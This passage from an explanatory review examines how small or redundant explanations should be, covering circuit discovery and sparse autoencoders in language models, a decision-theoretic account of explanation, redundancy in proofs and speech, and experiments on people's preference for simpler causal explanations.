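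Even small circuits can be difficult to understand one edge at a time. Senthil Kumar ablated every pair of edges in circuits from 48 runs. Every circuit, including those with only three edges, had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects.

Training the adapter changes the model, so it is unclear whether the condensed circuits explain the original model or the adapted one. The circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of the 11 settings where a comparison was possible, they also predicted the original model's errors better than circuits of equal size from the unmodified network. This is encouraging, but the original model may still compute its answers differently.

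### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the loan example, "low income" is the smallest sufficient reason for refusal, but debt and a missed payment provide another route to the same decision. Networks can also have backup routes. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that contribute little until researchers ablate the main heads, and then perform the same function. A search that discards the edges with the least effect in the intact model is likely to discard these backups. Circuit Condensation kept all three of the main heads that move the correct name to the output, but dropped three of their eight backups.

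Showing that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour does not show that it is necessary, so an engineer who tried to disable a behaviour by cutting every edge in its smallest known circuit might find that the behaviour persisted. In Senthil Kumar's tests of indirect object identification, however, cutting the circuit reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to chance.

Chen and colleagues showed that alternative circuits need not be backups. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could identify indirect objects with every edge outside it set to zero, then searched again, penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that appeared in either. As the researchers searched for more such circuits, up to 20, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking.

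When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and left everything else in place, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit may have needed the 96 edges it shared with the first, or the thousands of edges outside both circuits may have interfered with it. In either case, showing that a set of edges works in isolation does not show what it does inside the complete network.

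Differences in size between circuits can also be misleading, because a larger circuit doesn't necessarily implement a more complicated mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a task in which the model has to continue a repeated sequence. Some prompts used common words or word fragments and others used rare ones. The circuits for rare ones were systematically larger, but Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the computations differed. Edges found with one kind of prompt also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

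A penalty on size cannot reveal these alternatives, because it directs the search towards a single smallest answer. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) showed this on logic problems with a known set of subset-minimal solutions, about 18 per problem. A standard learning method with a size penalty found 1.3 of them on average. The paper's method, which rewards each solution for covering cases that the others miss, found 12.

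They then searched for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 476 components in their graph, on multiple-choice questions from three academic subjects. They found 14, 10 and 8 circuits. The circuits for the first subject used 189 components in total, but only seven appeared in every circuit. These circuits were less faithful than those of Chen and colleagues. Across the ten subjects in the wider experiment, the circuits closed only about 38% of the gap between a fully ablated network and the intact one on new questions. The variety may partly reflect a lenient test, since a looser standard of faithfulness admits more circuits.

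### Sparse autoencoders and the number of active features

Even a small circuit is hard to interpret if its parts have no clear meaning. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. *Sparse autoencoders* are small additional networks that try to break a model's activations into more meaningful units, called features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, give a common form:

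reconstruction = W_dec × TopK(W_enc × activation + b_enc) + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, gives every feature in a large dictionary a score. TopK keeps the *K* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, then adds the vectors of the remaining features, weighted by their scores. The two *b* terms are constants learned in training. Researchers train the model to make its reconstruction match the original activation. L0 is the number of features with a non-zero score, so in this design the researcher sets L0 by choosing *K*. A low L0 means there are fewer features to read for each input, and researchers hope that it also makes each feature specialise in one concept.

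A sparser description may use worse features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two separate directions, and both are active in any text about dogs. A dictionary that matches the model would use two features for dogs and one for other animals. But an autoencoder could be just as accurate with a "dog" feature that includes the animal direction and an "animal" feature that does not activate for dogs. If 20 of 100 animal texts were about dogs, the average number of active features (L0) would fall from 1.2 to 1, so training that rewards sparsity would favour the second dictionary.

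Researchers call this problem *feature absorption*. It is hard to notice because the "animal" feature responds correctly to cats, horses and most other examples. A reader would reasonably label that feature "animal" and wrongly conclude that the model did not represent a dog as an animal.

A badly chosen L0 can also lead an autoencoder to mix unrelated concepts. Suppose a model represents two concepts as perpendicular directions of length 1. Half the texts contain both concepts, a quarter contain only the first and a quarter contain only the second. The dictionary has two features, but the researcher sets *K* = 1, so only one can be active at a time.

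| Features in the dictionary | Error with both concepts | Error with only the first | Error with only the second | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First concept; second concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First concept; mixture of both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The dictionary with the correct features has four times the error of the one with the mixture, so training would favour the mixture. With *K* = 2, the correct features would reconstruct every text perfectly, but so would the first concept and the mixture if scores can be negative. The error would then favour neither dictionary. So an L0 that is too low can reward the wrong features, and raising it may not rule them out.

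These examples show what the training objective rewards, but not how often real autoencoders go wrong. That is hard to measure because nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained a small model on children's stories in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at once. They gave a sparse autoencoder the same dictionary size and the correct L0, and measured how closely its features matched the vectors that the neurons contribute. The closest features scored 0.465 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction.

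A *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, scored 0.709 with the same dictionary size and L0. The researchers therefore could not have used L0 to determine which method recovered the neurons better. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that even the correct L0 does not guarantee correct features.

Sparsity did seem to help when Korznikov and colleagues built it into the language model itself. They used another language model to describe individual neurons and then predict, from each description, which texts would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% of the time for a dense model with the same loss. This favours sparse activations, but a language model rather than a person read the descriptions.

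### Whether people understand smaller circuits better

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes two tests that would measure human understanding more directly. In the first, forward simulation, people use an explanation of a model's components to predict its behavior. In the second, people see outputs with errors and try to identify the cause, with or without an explanation. The researcher records accuracy in both tests and the time taken in the second.

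A brief search found no 2026 study that gave people circuits of different sizes and measured how well they understood them, though one may exist. Gao and colleagues' models would suit such a study. Researchers could show some participants the sparse model's circuit for closing brackets and others the dense model's larger one, then ask both groups when the model would fail on a long list. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, so the correct answer could be the same for both groups.

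Such a study would have to choose its participants carefully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that interpretability specialists may understand explanations that experts in the model's subject matter do not, and vice versa. Even if specialists understood the smaller circuit better, a programmer who wanted to know why the model had miscounted the brackets might not.

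## What counts as redundancy in an explanation

Researchers can test whether an edge in a circuit is redundant by removing it and checking whether the rest still performs the behaviour. Similarly, content in an explanation written for a person is redundant if the rest still accounts for what is being explained. But content can be redundant by this test for different reasons, and removing it sometimes leaves the reader worse off.

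### Four kinds of redundancy

Suppose the lender sends a longer letter to the applicant who has all three faults: "Your income is low. You do not earn enough. You also have high debt and a missed payment. We consider income when we decide on loans. You have banked with us for two years." The first sentence is enough to explain the refusal, and the other four are redundant in different ways.

| Kind of redundancy | Example from the letter | Why the lender could delete it |
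|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "You do not earn enough." | The first sentence already gives this reason |
| A further cause where one already suffices | "You also have high debt and a missed payment." | Low income leads to refusal by itself |
| Detail the reader could have inferred | "We consider income when we decide on loans." | A refusal for low income implies it |
| Irrelevant material | "You have banked with us for two years." | The rule ignores it |

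Scoring an explanation by word count penalises all four sentences, but recognising each one takes different knowledge. An editor could spot the repetition without knowing anything about the loan. The editor would need to know the lender's rule to recognise the irrelevant sentence, and would need to know what the applicant already understands about lending to recognise the inferable one.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, give an example of detail that a listener can infer. Alice comes back tanned from a work trip, and Bob asks why. "I was just in Rome" is enough, because Bob can work out that it was sunny and that she spent time outside. If he knew it had rained in Rome all week, the same answer would puzzle him. They note that a fuller answer may be better if such inferences take effort.

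Repetition may help or hinder a reader. The section on whether shorter explanations help people covers the experiments on repeated terms in rule sets and on redundancy in teaching. It is harder to classify an additional cause in an explanation as redundant, because that depends on what the reader wants to know.

### The second reason in the refusal letter

Once the letter has given the applicant's low income as a reason, mentioning her debt is redundant for explaining why she was refused. But she still needs to know about the debt to work out what she must change, as her second refusal showed.

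If a letter that answers the second question names all three faults, the lender could delete either the debt or the missed payment, but not both. An editor therefore can't decide whether one of these is redundant without checking whether the other stays in the letter.

She might also ask which entries in her file she should check for mistakes. In that case, none of the three listed faults is redundant. Whether a reason is redundant depends on the question being asked, so counting reasons isn't enough to measure redundancy.

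### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Harding and colleagues give a formal account of this dependence on the listener's purpose. Their model has a listener who has asked a why-question and a speaker who knows the answer. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The listener considers several situations possible and gives each a probability.
2. The speaker names one or more causes. The listener rules out every situation in which they did not cause the explanandum.
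3. The listener takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given the situations that remain.
4. The speaker works out what that action would earn in the true situation. This is the message's utility, *U*.
5. The speaker chooses the message with the highest value of *U* minus cost, where cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the message.

In their main example, Bob finds that someone has drunk his milk. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both took it, and he asks Alice, a neutral roommate, why it is gone. He wants to confront whoever was responsible. The payoffs are:

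| Bob's action | Only Charlie took it | Only Dana took it | Both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Confront Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confront both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both took the milk and Bob initially considers the three possibilities equally likely. If Alice says, "Charlie took it", Bob rules out Dana acting alone, which leaves two equally likely possibilities. Confronting Charlie and confronting both then have the same expected payoff of 0.5. If a perfectly rational Bob breaks the tie with a coin, he earns 1 when he confronts both and 0 when he confronts only Charlie, so the message is worth 0.5 on average. If Alice names both roommates, he confronts both and earns 1. Alice should therefore give the longer answer unless it costs over 0.5 more than the shorter one.

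These values are what Bob earns, not how much he gains from asking. Harding and colleagues define the goodness of an explanation as the listener's payoff with it minus the payoff without it. Bob would have confronted both roommates even if Alice had said nothing, because that action has the highest expected payoff when the probabilities are equal. He would have earned 1 anyway, so the full answer has a goodness of zero.

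The partial answer does worse because the listener in the definition of goodness also considers why the speaker chose those words. If naming two people takes no more effort than naming one, this Bob infers that Alice would have mentioned Dana had Dana been involved. He confronts only Charlie and earns 0, which gives the partial answer a goodness of −1. A true but incomplete explanation can therefore be worse than silence if the listener takes it to be complete. The applicant who reads "Your income is low" as the full explanation is in a similar position.

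Bob's prior beliefs can make the second name redundant. Suppose he knows that Dana takes his milk on 90% of days and Charlie on 10%, independently. On hearing "Charlie took it", he thinks there is a 90% chance that both did, because Charlie rarely acts alone. He confronts both and earns 1, so Alice gains nothing by adding Dana's name. "Dana took it" would work less well, because Bob would conclude that Dana probably acted alone. Harding and colleagues make the same point without specific numbers.

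They contrast the milk with an example in which the second cause doesn't affect the decision. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He doesn't know whether such fires are caused by thatch alone, drought alone, either one or only the combination, and he considers all four equally likely. He wants to replace his roof if thatch plays any part. In fact, fire requires both. "Because the roof was thatched" is enough for his decision. He would learn more about fires if the answer also mentioned the drought, but he should still do the same thing, so the longer answer is worse if there is any penalty for length.

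A perfectly rational Bob would replace his roof whatever Alice said, because thatch matters in three of the four cases. The example therefore works best with a Bob who usually, but not always, picks the better action, which the model also allows. At a moderate setting (a rationality parameter of 3), he replaces his roof 82% of the time if he hears nothing and 95% of the time if he hears about the thatch, whether or not Alice also mentions the drought. If she mentions only the drought, he replaces it 73% of the time, because he can rule out thatch as the sole cause. If Bob were also thinking of moving to an area without droughts, hearing about the drought as well would matter.

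Harding and colleagues propose a way to quantify redundancy in a message *m*. With the causal situation left implicit, it is:

*U*(*m*) − max over *m*′ ≠ *m* of *U*(*m*′)

This is the message's utility minus that of the best alternative. The printed formula has *m* instead of *m*′ in the last bracket, which must be a misprint, because it would subtract *U*(*m*) from itself and give zero for every message. Under the paper's description, a positive value means that the speaker would choose *m* over the others at equal cost, which also requires *m*′.

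On this scale, a larger value means less redundancy. Naming both milk thieves scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when Bob has no prior suspicions and 0 when he knows their habits. Naming both causes of the fire scores 0.

The term has a weakness if the alternatives include paraphrases. "Charlie and Dana took it" and "Both of your roommates took it" are equally useful, so each would score 0 against the other, even though Alice couldn't safely delete anything from either. Comparing a message only with shorter versions of itself would avoid this problem.

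To apply the account to explanations of AI systems, researchers would also need to know what the reader already believes and which decisions the reader faces, and to express the effort of reading in the same units as the benefit of a better decision. They rarely have this information. Harding and colleagues chose illustrative payoffs rather than measuring them. Their examples do show that one cannot tell from an explanation's length how much of it is redundant.

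### Redundancy as protection against error

So far, every statement in the explanations has been true. If some may be false, a second sufficient cause also makes the conclusion more likely to be justified. Suppose each entry in the loan file has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A refusal based on low income alone then has a 95% chance of being justified. If high debt and a missed payment are also on file, the refusal is unjustified only if the income entry is wrong and at least one of the other two is too, so the chance that it is justified rises to 99.5%.

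The effect is larger in long arguments, where errors accumulate. The table gives the probability that an argument holds if each step is 95% reliable. Steps fail independently in every row except the last.

| Structure of the argument | Probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| One chain of ten steps | 0.60 |
| One chain of twenty steps | 0.36 |
| Two separate chains of ten steps, either of which is enough | 0.84 |
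| Two chains of ten steps that share their first five | 0.73 |
| Two chains of ten steps that always fail together | 0.60 |

A single chain holds only if every step does, which gives a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The probability that two independent chains both fail is about 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, so the probability that at least one holds is about 0.84. The second and third rows both contain twenty steps, but the argument in the third is more than twice as likely to hold because its additional steps provide an alternative route instead of adding further requirements.

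Correlated errors reduce this benefit. If the two chains share their first five steps, a mistake in any of those steps invalidates both. If they always fail together, the second chain adds length but no protection. If the lender had confused the applicant with someone else, for example, all three entries could be wrong, and a letter with three reasons would then be no more reliable than a letter with one. Two explanations of an AI system may likewise agree because both rely on the same faulty assumption.

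In *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo (2020) ask why mathematicians are so confident in long proofs. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. They answer that a proof is a network rather than a chain. It uses many of its claims more than once, so several paths may connect an early claim to the conclusion.

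They built such networks from 48 proofs written with the proof-checking software Coq and from four texts by human authors. They then simulated a reader who leans slightly towards believing each claim and repeatedly revises that belief to fit the surrounding claims. Believing the premises can make the reader more confident in what follows from them, and a plausible result can also make the reader more confident in the steps that led to it.

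With a 1% error rate per step, the simulated reader's average belief in the final theorem ranged from 0.932 to more than 0.999 across the Coq proofs. It was 0.989 for the four-colour theorem, whose proof is a network of 12,407 claims. A single chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error. When the error rate falls below a certain level, belief jumps from doubt to near certainty, which Viteri and DeDeo compare to a phase transition.

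Viteri and DeDeo's network for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 142 claims, reached a lower figure of 0.941. They note that Wiles, who was writing for people, did not mention common axioms and lemmas every time he relied on them. This left fewer paths through the network, which made the jump to certainty harder. An editor might consider the omitted references redundant, but in the model they would strengthen belief.

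The simulation shows how confidence could arise, but not that the confidence is deserved. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with a flawed proof may still have many plausible consequences, which could make mathematicians believe it just as suddenly. They had no collection of invalid proofs for comparison, and they did not measure belief in real mathematicians. The paths in their networks also share claims, so an error in a heavily used lemma could undermine many paths at once. An explanation with many mutually supporting reasons may likewise persuade a reader whether or not it is faithful.

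### Over-informative descriptions in conversation

Linguists have studied how real speakers and listeners handle redundancy, mostly in descriptions of objects. They start from the maxim of quantity, which the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975. Under this maxim, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006), in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?*, tested whether speakers give enough information and whether they avoid giving more than enough. Ten students told a partner how to move objects on a table. When there were two apples, the speakers specified which one they meant on 98% of trials. When there was only one apple, they still added an unnecessary detail, such as mentioning the towel it was on, on 30% of trials. They therefore followed the first part of the maxim much more closely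 than the second.

In another experiment, 22 students rated spoken instructions from 1 to 5. With one apple on the table, "Put the apple in the box" averaged 4.91 and "Put the apple on the towel in the box" averaged 4.3, a statistically significant difference. But some of the other short instructions had left out necessary information, so Engelhardt and colleagues ran a follow-up in which every instruction was complete. The concise instructions averaged 4.69 and 4.64, depending on the destination, and the over-informative ones averaged 4.41 and 4.21. This difference was not significant, and they concluded that listeners do not judge over-informative instructions to be worse than concise ones.

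That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Concise instructions scored higher whenever they were complete, and a real difference can fail to reach significance in a small sample. Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, later found that speakers and listeners are sensitive to too much information as well as too little. They attributed the earlier result to pragmatic factors, which concern how people use language in context.

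Ratings measure preference, and redundancy may affect performance differently. When Engelhardt and colleagues tracked listeners' eyes, over-descriptions triggered movements that could indicate confusion. The wording may partly explain this, because an instruction that begins "Put the apple on the towel" briefly sounds complete. Engelhardt and colleagues also cite a 1982 study by Deutsch and Pechmann in which redundant descriptions such as "the red apple" appeared to make searches more efficient. Whether an unnecessary detail helps may depend on how easy it is to use.

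*When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) explains over-informative descriptions with a model from the same family as that of Harding and colleagues. In this version, a word can fit an object to a degree instead of being simply true or false of it. Suppose a speaker wants a small blue pin, and the other pins are a big blue one and a big red one. "The small pin" would be enough if meanings were exact, but people may disagree about what counts as small. Let "small" fit the right pin to a degree of 0.8 and each big pin to a degree of 0.2. A listener who chooses in proportion to fit then picks the right pin with a probability of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If "blue" fits blue pins to a degree of 0.99 and the red one to a degree of 0.01, "the small blue pin" raises this probability to 0.80, because the colour almost rules out the red pin. As with the second chain of reasoning, the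 extra word is redundant only if the first one is certain to work.

Redundant remarks can also change what a listener believes. If someone says, "Lisa went swimming. She brought her swimsuit!", the second sentence seems pointless, because swimmers normally bring one. A listener may make sense of it by inferring that Lisa usually forgets hers. *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022) showed that redundant remarks can trigger inferences of this kind, which make the remark informative. *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* reports that the inferences are stronger when the speaker stresses the remark or introduces it with "Oh yeah".

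The evidence for these inferences is indirect. Participants rated how typical the activity was for the person, and the researchers took a lower rating as a sign that the participant had drawn the inference. *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* notes that the earlier studies never elicited the inferences themselves.

If readers assume that everything in a refusal letter is there for a reason, irrelevant material could mislead them as well as waste their time. For example, a letter might truthfully say "You have banked with us for two years", even though the lender's rule doesn't use this fact. The applicant may conclude that two years is too short and wait another year before applying again.

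## Evidence that people prefer simpler explanations

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people prefer explanations that cite fewer causes. This is related to, but different from, a preference for explanations without unnecessary content. In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. Another was that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants judged the pregnancy explanation both more probable and better.

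Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that that result may not reflect a preference for simplicity at all. The longer explanation is true only if three separate things happened. If each of the four causes had an independent probability of 10%, the pregnancy would be a hundred times as probable as the other three causes together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked participants how probable each cause was, and in every scenario the product of the three probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause. Someone who cared only about probability would therefore have given the same ratings.

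### One disease or two

Lombrozo designed a task to vary simplicity and probability separately. Participants play a doctor on the planet Zorg, which has 750 alien inhabitants. One of them, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. The invented symptoms make it harder for participants to rely on what they know about real illnesses.

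Participants chose the "most satisfying" explanation from six options: each of the three diseases alone and the three possible pairs. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. When asked why, 39% of them said that one disease was more likely than two, another 39% said that Tritchet's syndrome was enough to account for both symptoms, and only 17% appealed to simplicity. Those who appealed to probability would have been right if the three diseases were about equally common.

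Lombrozo then told another 144 students how common each disease was. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 aliens, but the frequencies of the other two diseases differed between groups of students. In the most extreme group, those diseases affected 610 and 620 aliens. If they were independent, about 504 aliens would have both, about ten times as many as had Tritchet's syndrome. The table shows five of the eight groups.

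| Probability of one disease : two diseases | Chose one disease | Expected from probability alone | Expected if one disease starts with 4-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 2:3 | 61% | 40% | 73% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 9% | 29% |

The third column assumes that students divide in proportion to the probabilities, so that an explanation with a 40% chance of being right attracts 40% of them. In most groups, far more students chose one disease than this assumption implies. Lombrozo estimated that they behaved as if one disease had started out about four times as probable as two (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6), so two diseases had to be about four times as probable as one before half the students would choose them. Each row is based on only 18 students, so the individual percentages are rough.

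Most of the students could calculate a joint probability (69% did so correctly on a separate problem), but those who could were not significantly more likely than the others to choose two diseases. In a further experiment with the 2:3 frequencies, Lombrozo told participants that about 73 aliens had both single-symptom diseases, compared with 50 who had the disease that causes both symptoms. Only 17% then chose one disease, down from 61%. When participants were instead asked for the "most likely" explanation rather than the "most satisfying" one, without being told how many aliens had both diseases, 46% chose one disease, which was not a statistically significant drop.

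People who choose a simple explanation may also misjudge the evidence for it. In another version of the experiment, participants saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading the disease frequencies, and later estimated how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as probable as the single disease, participants who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, and those who had chosen two diseases estimated it at 8%. The single disease's true frequency was about 7%.

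### Children and a toy with two effects

In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Bonawitz and Lombrozo tested whether four- and five-year-olds share this preference, using a toy with a light and a fan. A blue chip dropped into the toy turned on both, a red chip turned on only the light, and a green chip turned on only the fan. The experimenter then knocked over a bag of chips, pretending it was an accident, and both the light and the fan came on. She said that one or two chips might have fallen into the toy and asked the child which ones. The researchers varied the mix of chips in the bag so that "red and green" was either as probable as "blue" or several times more probable. They also ran the task with adults.

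| Group | Probability of blue : red and green | Blue | Red and green | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1:1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Children | 1:6 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Adults | 1:1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Adults | 1:6 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

When the two answers were equally probable, the children named a blue chip far more often than a red chip and a green chip together, and almost a third still named a blue chip when it was six times less probable. A second experiment replaced the accident with a mechanical claw and used new colours, with similar results. The adults showed no preference for the single chip. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults may have found it easy to see which answer was more probable, and that people use simplicity as a guide when they have nothing better.

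However, some children in the first experiment gave more than a minimal explanation, even though a single chip would have been enough. Across all the groups, 12 of the 64 children gave other answers, eight of which accounted for both effects. Those eight must have included a blue chip and at least one unnecessary chip, as in "a blue and red chip".

### Counting only the unexplained causes

So far, the simpler explanation has been the one with fewer causes. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), Pacer and Lombrozo distinguish two ways to count them. *Node simplicity* counts every cause an explanation cites, while *root simplicity* counts only the root causes, those it cites but doesn't explain. In the Cheryl and Treda examples, the two counts are the same because none of the causes explains another.

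To separate the counts, Pacer and Lombrozo kept the aliens but changed which diseases cause which. Some participants learned about a chain and others about a diamond:

- *Chain:* Hummel's disease → Tritchet's disease → both symptoms.
- *Diamond:* Hummel's disease → Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease → both symptoms. The symptoms appear only if an alien has both Tritchet's and Morad's.

In both structures, aliens can also develop the later diseases without having Hummel's disease. Participants chose between an explanation that included Hummel's and one that said the alien did not have it.

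| Structure | Explanation | Causes cited | Root causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hummel's caused Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Tritchet's arose without Hummel's | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | Hummel's caused Tritchet's and Morad's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Tritchet's and Morad's arose without Hummel's | 2 | 2 | 17% |

People were about evenly split on the chain, where the explanations had the same number of root causes, and strongly preferred the longer explanation in the diamond, where it had fewer. If they preferred fewer causes of any kind, they would have avoided Hummel's disease in both structures.

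Probability could again explain this, since two diseases may be unlikely to strike the same alien without a common cause. In a second experiment, the 291 participants analysed therefore saw the disease records of 120 aliens before choosing. In one diamond group, twice as many aliens had developed Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's as with it. If people had followed probability alone, 33% would have chosen the explanation with Hummel's, but 69% did. In the chain, choices closely followed the frequencies. About half the people recruited had failed comprehension checks, which limits how far the results generalise, but the patterns were similar when the researchers applied looser criteria.

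Adding a common cause can therefore make an explanation longer but simpler by root simplicity, the measure people seem to follow. Suppose the refused applicant's low income, high debt and missed payment all resulted from losing her job. A letter that lists only those three faults gives three root causes. A letter that also says the job loss led to them gives four causes, but only the job loss is a root cause. The second letter is therefore simpler by root simplicity, though it would score worse on a measure that counts every reason. However, if the lender's rule considers only the three faults, the second letter explains her circumstances as well as the lender's decision.

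That application goes beyond the experiment. In the diamond, the explanation with two causes denied Hummel's disease rather than omitting it, so participants never compared an account with a common cause to the same account without one. The denial also added words. In the sample wording that Pacer and Lombrozo print, the explanation with two causes is 23 words long and the one with three causes is 20, so counting words would rank the pair in the opposite order from counting causes.

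Participants' use of the word "simple" also did not match the kind of simplicity that guided their choices. In the second experiment, 25 people justified their choice by appealing to simplicity, and 22 of them had chosen the explanation with fewer causes overall. Asking users whether an explanation is simple may therefore measure something other than the kind of simplicity they prefer.

### Why people prefer fewer causes

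People may use simplicity to estimate probability. In Bayesian reasoning, an explanation's *posterior* is its probability given the evidence. It depends on the *prior*, which is how probable the explanation was before anyone saw the evidence, and the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 people to estimate the priors and likelihoods of one-disease and two-disease explanations. Some also estimated the posteriors, while the others rated how satisfying the explanations were.

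On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the single disease an average prior of 33 and the pair of diseases 23. The likelihoods were 81 for the single disease and 66 for the pair. Simplicity thus influenced both ratings, but it also seemed to have a separate effect. After the researchers adjusted for the priors and likelihoods, the single disease still scored about 28 points higher for both probability and satisfaction.

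In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 233 new participants the priors and likelihoods that participants in the first study had estimated. The single disease's remaining advantage in probability fell from about 28 points to 13. Its advantage in satisfaction fell only to 24, which was not a significant change. People therefore seem to rely less on simplicity when they have better information about probability, but to keep finding simple explanations satisfying for other reasons. A high score on a satisfaction questionnaire may therefore not mean that the respondent believes the explanation is true.

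Another possibility is that people neglect the causes listed as absent in an explanation. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo use the example of a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only slow running, and a winding malfunction causes only skipping. Suppose each fault is present in 80% of clocks, independently. Participants compare "misplaced spring-plugs, and neither of the other faults" with "worn gears and a winding malfunction, but not misplaced spring-plugs".

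| How the reader treats the absent faults | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |
| Ignores them | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |

Faults are rarely absent in these clocks, and the single-fault explanation requires two faults to be absent, so the two-fault explanation is four times as probable. A reader who ignores the absences would think the single fault more probable. If each fault is present in only 20% of clocks, the single fault is more probable whether or not the absences are counted.

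Participants favoured the single fault on average, whether faults were rare or common. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour the single fault, the average was 1.84 for rare faults and 1.13 for common ones. If they had taken the absences into account, they should have favoured two faults when faults were common, as strongly as they favoured one when faults were rare.

The neglect was weaker when the absences mattered more to the outcome. In one scenario, exactly four ounces of oil have gone from a factory's store-room. Either machine A needed four ounces, or machines B and C needed two each. If all three had needed oil, eight ounces would have gone, so participants had a reason to consider which machines did not need any. When causes were common, the average preference for the single cause was 0.72 in scenarios like this one and 1.67 in similar scenarios where the absent causes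 made no difference. (The paper's text gives these two averages the other way round, which contradicts its own analysis that the preference weakened.) In a third study, the preference also weakened when the scenario described each absence as having its own effects, such as a machine running in low-power mode instead of being off.

Neglect of absent causes may help explain the difference between children and adults in the toy experiment. At the supposedly equal odds, the probability that a blue chip fell in, alone or with another chip, was 0.21, the same as for a red and a green chip together. But the probability that a blue chip fell in alone was only 0.07. An adult who took "a blue chip" to mean "only a blue chip" would have had good reason to prefer red and green.

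Ignoring the words "does not have Hummel's disease" cannot account for the preference for fewer root causes. In one of the diamond groups, 18 aliens had all three diseases, and another 18 had Tritchet's and Morad's but not Hummel's. Someone who ignored those words would have counted all 36 in favour of the explanation with two root causes, yet participants still preferred the explanation that included Hummel's.

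Pacer and Lombrozo propose that root causes are useful because knowing about one lets people predict several effects, and may let them prevent all of them at once. If so, the preference should be weaker when the root has little influence. They tested this by changing how often Hummel's led to the other two diseases, while keeping the odds at two to one against the explanation that included Hummel's. When aliens with Hummel's were hardly more likely than others to have both diseases, 53% of participants chose that explanation, and the share rose as the link grew stronger. Even 53% is well above the 33% expected from the probabilities, so usefulness is probably not the whole reason.

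Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Doing things efficiently*, propose a broader account in which people's preference for simple explanations reflects a general liking for efficient means. On this account, a single cause that produces two effects resembles a tool that does two jobs. In their seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 participants, statistical information often weakened the preference for simple explanations and sometimes reversed it. This fits Lombrozo's finding that most people stopped favoring the single-disease explanation once they knew how many aliens had both of the other diseases.

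### Choosing what to believe and choosing how much to say

In all these tasks, people choose between rival hypotheses about what happened. Treda has one set of diseases or another, and a participant who picks the wrong set is mistaken. A measure of explanation size instead ranks shorter and longer statements of the same true account. For example, the lender knows that the refused applicant has a low income, high debt and a missed payment, and has to decide only how many of these to mention. People may prefer hypotheses with fewer causes without preferring explanations that omit some of the known causes.

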